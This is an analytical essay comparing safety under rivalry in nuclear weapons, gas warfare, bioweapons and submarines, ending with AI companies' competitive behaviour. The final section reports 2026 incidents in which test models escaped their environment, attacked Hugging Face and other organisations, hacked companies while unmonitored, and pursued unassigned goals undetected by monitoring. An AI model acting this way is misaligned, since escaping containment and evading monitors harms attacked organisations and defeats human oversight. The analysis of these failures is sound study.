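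In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for the W88 warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to carry seven warheads on each missile instead of eight, give up perhaps 10 per cent of the missile's range or accept a somewhat smaller yield. Armstrong and colleagues assume this trade-off in their model, where greater safety means worse performance. Officials also thought the safety benefit was negligible, because the missiles were at sea or on isolated bases.

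The Drell panel, however, could not say whether the existing design met modern safety standards, because the data for a credible analysis did not exist. The warheads sit around the missile's third stage, which contains a propellant that can detonate. If that happened while a crane was loading the missile, it might set off the warheads' explosives. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent.

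Safety modifications also competed with new weapons for money. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to schedule modifications to some older bombs, provided they did not interfere with buying new ones. Schlosser cites an official estimate of $360 million for modifying the Air Force's two most widely used bombs. The Air Force was then planning to spend at least $10 billion on equipping B-52s with cruise missiles, so the modifications would have cost less than 4 per cent as much. Work on one of those two bombs, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

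But the continual introduction of new weapons also brought safety devices into service. It was the main reason half the stockpile had enhanced detonation safety by 1990, when the Cold War was only just ending. Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development from 1973, refused to approve new designs without it. He noted that the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as they required no changes to its current aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money.

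The arms race therefore sped up the adoption of safety devices in new weapons, because the United States kept replacing its arsenal. But it slowed their adoption in old weapons, because officials expected to replace those weapons soon and saw little point in paying to modify them. Some of the old weapons then stayed in service for many more years.

Rivalry also increased the number of weapons exposed to accidents. If each weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident, the total risk is one in 10,000 for a country with 100 weapons and one in 100 for a country with 10,000. In the late 1980s, the government was still moving nuclear weapons about a million miles a year on more than 1,000 vehicle trips. Even if safety devices had taken just as long to arrive without an arms race, fewer people would have been in danger in the meantime.

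### Pride, secrecy and devices that failed

Some of the resistance had little to do with the Soviet Union. Sandia's staff presented sensors that would keep a weapon from arming if someone mishandled it, and called them "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off. In early 1974 Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, proposed modifying or retiring older weapons, and met opposition from Sandia's own managers. Stevens recalls that some feared the proposal would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, and others wanted to spend the money on research.

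Fowler nevertheless sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter naming seven types of air-delivered weapon that needed to be modified or retired. Stevens says officials mostly responded by delaying, asking for one study after another. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had become a senior Pentagon official, took the warning as an attack on how he and his colleagues managed the stockpile.

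No one both understood the danger and had the power to remove it. Sandia understood the devices but could not make the armed forces modify weapons they already held. The service that used a weapon also chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that service. The Drell panel considered this a conflict of interest. This arrangement could delay safety work in any large organisation, even one with no foreign enemy.

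Secrecy kept weapon designers from learning how serious the problem was. Peurifoy said he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the reports. He read them in 1973, was frightened, and began his campaign. The rivalry caused some of this secrecy, which was meant to keep information from the Soviet Union. But Schlosser reports that the armed services stopped telling Peurifoy about accidents after he began to complain. He had the necessary clearances, so this can hardly have been a precaution against Soviet spies.

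The armed forces also had good reasons to distrust safety devices. The batteries in early coded locks could run down without warning and leave a weapon impossible to unlock. The W-47, a warhead for submarine missiles, contained a wire that absorbed neutrons to prevent a nuclear explosion until a mechanism pulled it out. The wire became brittle with age and could break during arming, and the piece left inside might stop the warhead from working. Designers spent four years trying to repair the mechanism, but the Navy eventually had to replace all the warheads.

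These technical failures mattered so much because of the arms race. Only a country without a rival, which did not rely on its weapons to deter an attack, could tolerate some that might not work. Walske's 1968 rule on one-point safety also addressed the problem by requiring designers to make the explosive and the core safe in themselves, without a removable device like the wire.

No one can say how much of the 18-year delay in adopting the devices each cause explains. The strongest evidence that rivalry contributed is that the Pentagon usually put new weapons and military requirements first when money was short or performance was at stake. The Drell panel likewise concluded that the country had not treated safety with the same urgency as military requirements during the Cold War. But the officers and officials who resisted modifying old weapons accepted the same devices in new ones, where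 they cost the services little, and this is the strongest evidence that rivalry was not the only cause.

### Why the last missiles came off alert in 1990

By the late 1980s, Sandia was most concerned about the short-range attack missile (SRAM-A), which B-52 bombers carried while waiting on runways, ready to take off. Its W69 warhead had neither enhanced detonation safety nor insensitive explosives, and was one of the weapons in Fowler's letter. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later told a closed Senate hearing that a different wind could have caused a disaster worse than Chernobyl.

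The missile came off alert in 1990, as the Cold War was ending. The timing suggests that the government could finally afford to be careful, but the campaign against the missile had begun to succeed before the rivalry faded:

| Date | The missile | The Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | A review panel under Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, criticises its safety | |
| Spring 1989 | Peurifoy briefs Senator John Glenn, who alerts the energy secretary, James Watkins | |
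| November 1989 | | The Berlin Wall falls |
| May 1990 | Congress holds hearings, and the *Washington Post* publishes leaked concerns | |
| 8 June 1990 | Defense Secretary Dick Cheney takes the missile off alert | |
| December 1990 | Cheney makes the removal permanent, and the Drell panel reports | |
| September 1991 | | President Bush takes all bombers off alert |

The campaign and the publicity probably determined which weapon was removed and when. The government removed the missile within weeks of the hearings and newspaper reports, but kept B-52s with other nuclear weapons on alert for another 15 months. If it had acted only because it felt safer, it would more likely have taken all the bombers off alert than removed only the missile that the engineers had complained about.

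The end of the Cold War probably made the decision easier. Peurifoy and his colleagues had been making much the same case since 1974. By mid-1985 they had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, about 800 of them from outside Sandia, and the missile was still on alert. By 1990 fewer old weapons remained, so removing them cost less, and the Soviet threat was receding. Moe recalled much heavier resistance earlier, when fixing everything would have cost far more. The Drell panel argued that the new political conditions allowed a different balance between safety and military performance. But the engineers had also failed for years to reach anyone senior enough to overrule the services, and they might have succeeded sooner if they had found someone like Watkins in the 1970s.

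If the arms race had been the main obstacle, the remaining safety work should have gone quickly after 1991. Many old weapons were retired. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an analysis by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, concluded that these retirements had helped resolve most of the panel's concerns. It also concluded that further retirements and changes in how the military deployed its weapons were the best ways to reduce the remaining danger.

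Fitting new devices into weapons took longer. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes a continuing search for strong links small enough for older weapons that had no room for the usual kind, according to a summary by President and the Bomb. The Navy also kept the conventional explosive in its W88 warhead. By then the obstacles were the size of the warheads and the cost of redesigning them. The Cold War still had an influence, because designers had made those warheads small and light to compete with the Soviet Union.

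## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear submarines compared

Officials could postpone fitting a nuclear safety device for years without seeing anyone hurt, because the accident it guards against may never happen. Poison gas in the First World War injured unprotected soldiers within minutes, so armies that raced to develop new gases also had to develop protection, and they usually did so in weeks or months.

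### Gas and gas masks

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. They wanted to break the deadlock of trench warfare, and industry already made chlorine in bulk. The historian Simon Jones, in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*, writes that the Germans also thought the Allies had too little chemical industry to respond in kind. The Germans were not trying to beat an Allied gas programme, though a false belief about one may have played a part. Heller (1984), in *Chemical Warfare in World War I*, suggests that newspaper stories about a French explosive with deadly fumes may have encouraged German research.

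At least two German deserters had revealed the plan to the Allies and shown their captors simple masks. Cook explains in *Through Clouded Eyes* that Allied generals took no precautions because they had no idea what a gas attack would be like. The Allies responded quickly after the first attack. Two days later, Canadian soldiers survived a second one by breathing through cloth soaked in urine, which partly neutralised the chlorine. Volunteers in Britain made 30,000 cotton pads in 36 hours, and the army issued pads to its troops on 3 May.

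The table gives the delays for British and Canadian troops. The date for mustard gas comes from the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Gas Warfare in World War I*.

| Gas | First major use | First protection | Later protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 22 April 1915 | Cotton pads, after 11 days | Chemically treated hoods, after about 3 months |
| Phosgene | December 1915 | An improved hood, already in use | A box respirator for every man at the front, after more than a year |
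| Mustard gas | 12 July 1917 | The box respirator, already in use, for the lungs and eyes | Skin still exposed in August 1918, after 13 months |

Phosgene, which is about a hundred times more toxic than chlorine, is the clearest case of a defence being ready before an attack. British intelligence learned in the autumn of 1915 that Germany planned to use it, and Russia gave Britain the formula for a solution that would block it. Jones credits the rapid issue of an improved hood with thwarting the German attack that December.

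Higher concentrations soon penetrated the hoods, but the chemist Edward Harrison and a small team had already begun work, in July 1915, on a mask with a separate filter box. The filter needed granules that would absorb many gases without crumbling into a choking dust, and Harrison found a way to make them after 49 attempts. The first version was ready by the end of the year, and every man at the front had a compact one by early 1917. The research lag was therefore about six months and the adoption lag a little over a year, compared with 15 and 18 years for nuclear safety devices. Urgency explains only part of the difference, because masks are also much easier to replace than warheads. The hurry also harmed the chemists, who tested gases on themselves, sometimes until they passed out.

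Mustard gas injured parts of the body that a mask did not cover. It is an oily liquid that burns the skin several hours after contact, and the first British troops exposed to it noticed so little that they left their masks off. Wearing a mask did not always prevent injury. *Wisdom from the past* includes a report by three army doctors, Stack, Coombs and Rolfe, who studied 67 early patients and recorded that gas helmets were used in 53 cases. In August 1918 a British sergeant lay in a contaminated shell hole without feeling anything wrong, while the liquid soaked his uniform and blistered his back and legs.

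Chemists also looked for ways to defeat the masks. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* describes German "mask crushers", irritant arsenic compounds so fine that they passed through the filters. Soldiers who tore off their masks to sneeze or vomit would then breathe in a deadlier gas. The shells dispersed the compounds poorly, and armies added smoke filters to their masks. Engineers working on nuclear weapon safety had no such opponent, because the Soviet Union was not trying to make American bombs explode by accident. A rival that works to defeat a control method can reopen the control gap even when research on control is going well.

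### Armies that prepared less

The United States is the closest example of how gas protection would have developed without an enemy. When it entered the war in April 1917, two years after Ypres, it still had no gas masks and no concrete plans to make any, according to Heller. In May the army asked for 25,000. American companies copied the British respirator and made 20,088, but British experts rejected them, partly because chloropicrin gas could get through the facepiece. The US Army was also short of aircraft and artillery, so the lack of masks was partly due to general unreadiness. Even so, an army under gas attack evidently develops protection much faster than one that only knows of attacks on others. But people who never face gas don't need masks, so the speed of British research doesn't mean that the race made soldiers safer.

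Russia faced the same German gas as Britain and France and suffered the most gas casualties. The first cylinder attack on its troops, in May 1915, killed about 6,000. Russian chemists knew enough to help the British against phosgene, but their own government put few resources into protection and issued masks that worked badly. Russia had a strong reason to protect its soldiers, but that was not enough without the money and organisation to do it.

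### Protecting one side or everyone

A mask protects the army that owns it, whatever the enemy does, and can also help that army attack. At Ypres the German infantry had only cotton wadding over their faces, and after seeing what the chlorine had done, they did not want to advance any farther that night. This resembles the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which safety helps a developer win, so rivalry gives everyone a reason to be safe. But masks protected only the army's own soldiers, and better masks gave the enemy a reason to look for gases that could defeat them.

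A ban protects both sides only as long as both keep to it. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. German planners chose to release gas from cylinders partly because these were not projectiles. Five days after the first attack, the British cabinet authorised retaliation, and British troops released chlorine that September. The war had destroyed the existing ban within days, although it also led to a good mask in under two years.

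A vaccine can protect everyone, even if a weapons programme developed it. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* reports that a Soviet military institute began developing a human anthrax vaccine in 1935. The army gave it to more than 90,000 soldiers during the Second World War, and a related programme for farm animals reduced anthrax in cattle and people tenfold. An army has little reason to keep a vaccine from civilians, but it has less reason to pay for filters and inspections that mainly protect people living near its laboratories than to pay for vaccines.

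### A race with a rival that had stopped

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons but secretly expanded its own programme, as Infection Control Today recounts. The convention had no inspections, so neither government could check on the other.

This was no longer an arms race in the strict sense, because only one side was building up. The Soviet side may not have known that. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. If Soviet leaders agreed with them, they were racing an imaginary programme, much as the Allies had done with the German atomic bomb, and inspections might have slowed them down. But they may instead have believed Nixon and seen a chance to gain an advantage,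 in which case the American halt made the Soviet programme more attractive. Alibek's recollections are not enough to establish whether the leaders believed Nixon.

Either way, one side's restraint did not end the other side's programme. This counts against the idea that states build a dangerous weapon only because their rival is building the same one. It is weaker evidence about what states would do without any rivalry, because the United States and the Soviet Union were still competing in other weapons.

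### The Sverdlovsk release

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The secret police had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers began with a government list of 68 dead. They removed three people whose autopsy samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man. Other estimates, based on much weaker evidence, range from about 105 deaths to a thousand.

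Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. To test this, the researchers interviewed families and tried to work out where each patient had been during the day. They could map 66 of the 77 patients, and 60 of these had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the laboratory. Farm animals died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and seldom again that month. The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

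*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and that the machines then ran for several hours. Meselson and colleagues left the cause open. A maintenance error like this could happen in an ordinary vaccine factory, so it is weak evidence that competition with the United States made the staff careless.

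The effects of secrecy are clearer. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what disease they were dealing with. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. Of the 66 people who died, at least 39 first felt ill on 9 April or later, according to dates the researchers collected. Prompt antibiotics can save people who have inhaled anthrax. If the laboratory's staff knew about the leak at once, an immediate warning would have given doctors a week or more to treat these people before they fell ill. From mid-April, clinics did vaccinate about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people considered eligible, using the vaccine the military institute had developed.

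The convention gave the Soviet government an extra reason to hide the leak, because admitting it could have exposed an illegal programme. A ban without inspections may therefore have made the surviving programme more dangerous to people living nearby. But the government hid accidents that broke no treaty, so it might have hidden this one anyway.

The cover-up worked for years. According to the National Security Archive, Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later led the investigation, at first doubted that there had been an accident. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson's team could not begin work in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. For 13 years, other laboratories that handled anthrax had no reliable public account to learn from.

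### Soviet nuclear submarines

In the late 1950s Soviet leaders wanted to catch up with the American nuclear submarine fleet, and they put speed ahead of safety. Workers began assembling K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, in October 1958, and it was at sea for trials by July 1960. Fires and accidents killed several people during its construction. On a test dive, water poured into the reactor compartment because workers had left out a gasket. Many naval officers thought the new submarines were unfit for combat but did nothing to stop them from sailing because they feared punishment.

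On 4 July 1961, K-19 was in the North Atlantic when one of its two reactors lost its coolant. The design included a backup cooling system, but the builders had not installed it. Crew members welded a replacement together in intense radiation and prevented a meltdown. Eight of them died within three weeks, and 14 more men died within two years. The captain refused help from nearby American warships because he feared giving away military secrets.

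The official inquiry blamed a drop of molten metal that had cracked a cooling pipe during welding. A retired Soviet admiral claimed instead that the builders had tested the pipes without a pressure gauge and subjected them to twice the permitted pressure. On either account, poor work in the shipyard caused the fault. The missing backup system is better evidence that haste did harm, because it was a known control method and the navy went to sea without it.

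Haste in the 1950s can't explain all the later accidents. In February 1965, workers refuelling the submarine K-11 had a reactor accident, decided to carry on and had another five days later. In 1970, K-320 had a reactor accident while still under construction. In August 1985, when the Soviet Union had been running nuclear submarines for more than 25 years, there was an explosion on K-431, also during refuelling. Secrecy may be one reason the problems continued. The survivors of the K-19 accident had to swear not to discuss it and could tell their story only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

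### Two standards in one American submarine

The US Navy was in the same race but has reported no comparable reactor accident on its submarines. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran its nuclear propulsion programme, set strict standards and enforced them. He also held a post in the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it harder for the Navy to overrule him. But the United States had started first, and in many models a leader has more room to be careful than a laggard. The country also had richer industries and a freer press, so the contrast with the Soviet Union isn't enough to tell how much Rickover's system achieved.

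On 10 April 1963, the American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), presented to a committee of Congress, gives the Navy's best explanation. A joint in a seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

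The Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers used a new ultrasonic test to check 145 of them, as many as they could without delaying the vessel. They found that 14 per cent were below standard. At that rate, about 420 joints in the whole submarine would have been faulty. The shipyard had a test that worked and an alarming result, but the submarine sailed with most of its joints unchecked.

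Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* reports that workers built the submarine's nuclear power plant to exacting tolerances. Elsewhere on the Thresher, they treated the design criteria as goals and took liberties to finish on time, although the written specifications were fairly similar. Both parts were built for the same submarine during the same race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Rickover's organisation enforced its rules for the nuclear parts and nobody did the same for the pipes.

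Rivalry may still have contributed to the hurry. EB Landing's *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2022) lists schedule pressure among the failings behind the disaster. But shipyards building civilian ships have deadlines too, and the accounts of the Thresher don't tie the schedule to anything the Soviet Union was doing.

### The SUBSAFE rules

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive because it did not yet know what had gone wrong. It gave up some military performance at a tense point in the arms race, only six months after the Cuban missile crisis. Within two months the Navy had created a submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, and it issued the programme's rules that December.

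SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface after flooding. Workers must record the materials, welds and tests for each of these parts and sign for what they did. Without such records the Navy will not certify a submarine, however good the work may be. Three separate offices share control:

- Engineers set the technical standards and decide whether to allow an exception.
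- Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and must also follow the standards.
- A safety office audits the work and has to approve the records before a submarine goes to sea.

A manager therefore can't waive a test to save time. The Navy reviews the evidence before the first sea trials and again before it allows unrestricted operations.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. By 2003, when Sullivan testified, it had lost only one more, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. If the old rate had continued for those 40 years, it would have lost about 13. This comparison overstates the rules' effect, because the earlier period included two world wars and more primitive submarines, but the rules probably still helped. The U.S. Naval Institute argues, from inquiry records released since 2020, that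 the rules could have prevented the loss of the Thresher.

Callaghan (1987), in *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities*, found that the safety improvements also made the submarine force more reliable in operation. Like the gas mask, SUBSAFE therefore made forces more useful in war, whereas officers feared that a lock on a nuclear weapon would delay a launch.

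Reviews in the mid-1980s found that the discipline had weakened. Staff had become complacent and had again begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had set up an independent safety office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the reviews more urgent. The reviewers blamed the complacency on past success, not on new pressure from the Soviet Union, and an organisation without a rival can decline in the same way.

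### Who is harmed, who can refuse and who finds out

The programmes differed in who suffered from a failure, who had the power to prevent it and how soon outsiders learned of it.

| | Who suffered | Who could refuse | When outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915–18 | Soldiers on both sides | Army commanders, one at a time | At once |
| K-19, 1961 | The crew | Officers who feared punishment | Mostly after the Soviet collapse |
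| Thresher, 1963 | The crew and 17 civilians | No independent safety office | At once, with hearings in Congress that year |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Workers and residents nearby | Only the military, as far as historians know | Rumours in 1980, firm evidence from 1992 |

Harm to its own people was not always enough to make a state careful. Gas and reactor leaks both injured servicemen, but the Soviet navy tolerated the danger from its reactors for decades. Gas caused thousands of casualties at a time and could lose an army a battle, so generals could not ignore it. Reactor accidents were rare, and the officials who set the schedules did not sail on the submarines. The US Navy routinely had designers and senior managers on board during sea trials, so they shared some of the crew's risk.

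The power to refuse works only if nobody can bypass it. The commanders of two German armies refused to use gas because they thought it immoral, so the high command found a third commander who would. The British general Douglas Haig had the authority to postpone the September 1915 attack when the wind was doubtful, but he let it go ahead. Gas drifted back into British trenches and put more than 2,500 of his soldiers in hospital. SUBSAFE was stronger because every submarine needed the safety office's approval, and a programme manager who disliked the office's decision could not seek approval elsewhere.

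Seeing a danger helped most when the people who saw it had the power to act. Everyone at Ypres could see that soldiers needed masks, and the army could order them. After the Thresher sank, Congress questioned the Navy in public, which gave reformers such as Rickover more influence. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the people who knew most about it had the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

These three explanations fit the cases well partly because there are so few cases. A reader could conclude that arms races ruin safety from K-19 and Sverdlovsk alone, or the opposite from gas masks and SUBSAFE alone. Famous accidents are also a biased sample, because careful programmes rarely have notable accidents and secretive ones hide theirs. In a fairer test, researchers would list every major weapons programme of a period before looking at safety records. They would then judge who bore the harm, who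 could refuse and how visible failures were, without knowing which programmes had accidents.

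## What AI companies have done under competition

The best available evidence of how competition affects AI companies comes from cases where a company changed its behaviour after a competitor's move. Every leading developer has rivals, so nobody can compare today's industry with one run by a single company. Google announced a conversational AI system called LaMDA in May 2021 and for the next 18 months let outsiders try only limited versions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks later and opened it to the public in March 2023.

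That April, Bloomberg reported that one Google employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that a review team had found it was not ready. The manager in charge of the review said senior executives had then approved a limited experiment. Google already had the technology when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the launch affected Google's willingness to release it rather than its invention. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes, and Google might have become more willing to release one if it had learned this some other way.

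### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one recalled that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed the shorter testing time on pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, since computers can run tests faster than people can, but automation helps less if testers need two months to work out what to test for.

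Emails written before the 2026 accidents are better evidence of haste than later recollections. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes messages in which two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to be quick so that the models could be released on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces the employees' account, in which they say the company took no extra precautions. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations.

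In their reply, the executives mentioned a deadline but no rival, and deadlines can cause haste without competition, as the Osprey programme showed. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the motive. Some employees who complained about security came to believe that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. But this was their impression, and the complaints had begun before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no mass-market product to defend.

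Rapid growth is another possible cause. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that Joshua Saxe, the technical head of an AI security company, blamed both OpenAI's extraordinary expansion over four years and its focus on beating competitors. A monopolist with a popular new product could expand just as fast. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes every safety report seriously, but accepted that it needs to improve faster.

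Haste doesn't explain every failure. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. Testers often remove a model's restrictions to find out the worst it could do, and a company without rivals would have the same reason to do so. Without those restrictions, it would have to rely on the test environment to contain the model and on monitoring to catch an escape. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its models were doing. Schedule pressure better explains why executives added nothing after the warning.

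These incidents also conflict with the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model that a new system becomes dangerous only when a company deploys it. The danger came during testing, before customers or competitors had seen the systems. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use the models themselves. A company could therefore pass every pre-release test after taking its greatest risk months earlier. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its safeguards for models in internal use.

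### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each ability requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included provisions about competitors in their frameworks.

| Date | Company | Commitment or change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause training if its models' abilities outrun its safeguards, except in an extreme emergency |
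| October 2024 | Anthropic | Says it may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Says it may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the general promise to pause |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Is rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face attack |

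Anthropic wrote in its 2024 policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in response to a rival's actions, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It also promised to press the American government for regulation. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "we may adjust our requirements", but promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. A developer without rivals would not need such clauses, so they are unusually direct evidence that competition can keep control methods out of use. However, they do not prove that either company has lowered its safeguards under them.

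The reasoning behind the clauses is sound for only some dangers. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a model without safeguards, adding safeguards to an equally capable model protects few people. But a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger whatever other developers do. If each of five companies has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster in this way, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one company removes its own risk, the total falls to 7.8 per cent, so its safeguards are worth having even when the other four are careless.

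Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that promising to stop alone made little sense while competitors kept going. Anthropic had other reasons for the change, including the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead also allows a developer to be careful. But in a close race every company can believe that another is ahead, so a policy like Anthropic's would not require any of them to stop.

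Companies have also tightened their safeguards while competing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its rules after Astra, a model it had not yet released, came close to a critical level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed in this category, which requires stronger safeguards before release.

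### Money, people and computing power

Companies seldom publish figures that would show whether competition takes resources away from safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

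Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. When several companies compete, a researcher who leaves one can keep studying the most advanced models at another, which would be impossible under a monopoly. Staff losses at one company therefore overstate the loss to the field, and competition for researchers gives companies some reason to support safety work. Amodei's practice of asking recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down also depends on researchers having several employers to choose from.

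Changes to teams are also hard to interpret from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even an agreed account of the reorganisation would not show how much of the work had stopped and how much had moved to other teams.

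The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that about 2 per cent of all AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, although the yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period. The count ends just as ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how the share changed once competition intensified. It also leaves out work that companies keep private.

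The delay caused by a particular safeguard is easier to estimate. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research, the same computing power would support 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, as much work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress, so the overhead would slow progress by about 9 per cent. Work that used to take a year would take about 13 months. A company six months ahead could keep its lead despite that delay, but one two weeks ahead might lose it within the year.

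### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

The Hugging Face attack changed what the companies said about the speed of development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research environments, expand monitoring of its models' written reasoning and advance alignment research. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, echoed the warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

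Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been helping to build its own successors since about the summer, and progress had become drastically faster. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of AI agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

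Under his plan, companies would continue developing AI but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The other two steps depend on others. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

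Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would admit evaluators too. He wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has significant costs (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Outsiders can see when OpenAI releases a model, but not when it would have released the same model without the promise to slow down.

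Despite competition, senior people at rival AI companies have warned together that AI could soon speed up its own development. They did so in a paper published on 28 September. Chan was the lead author, and the co-authors included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and the shares of AI companies fell after the essay. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. A monopolist that had borrowed and spent this much would also be in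 a hurry to earn it back, but it would not have to fear losing customers to competitors.

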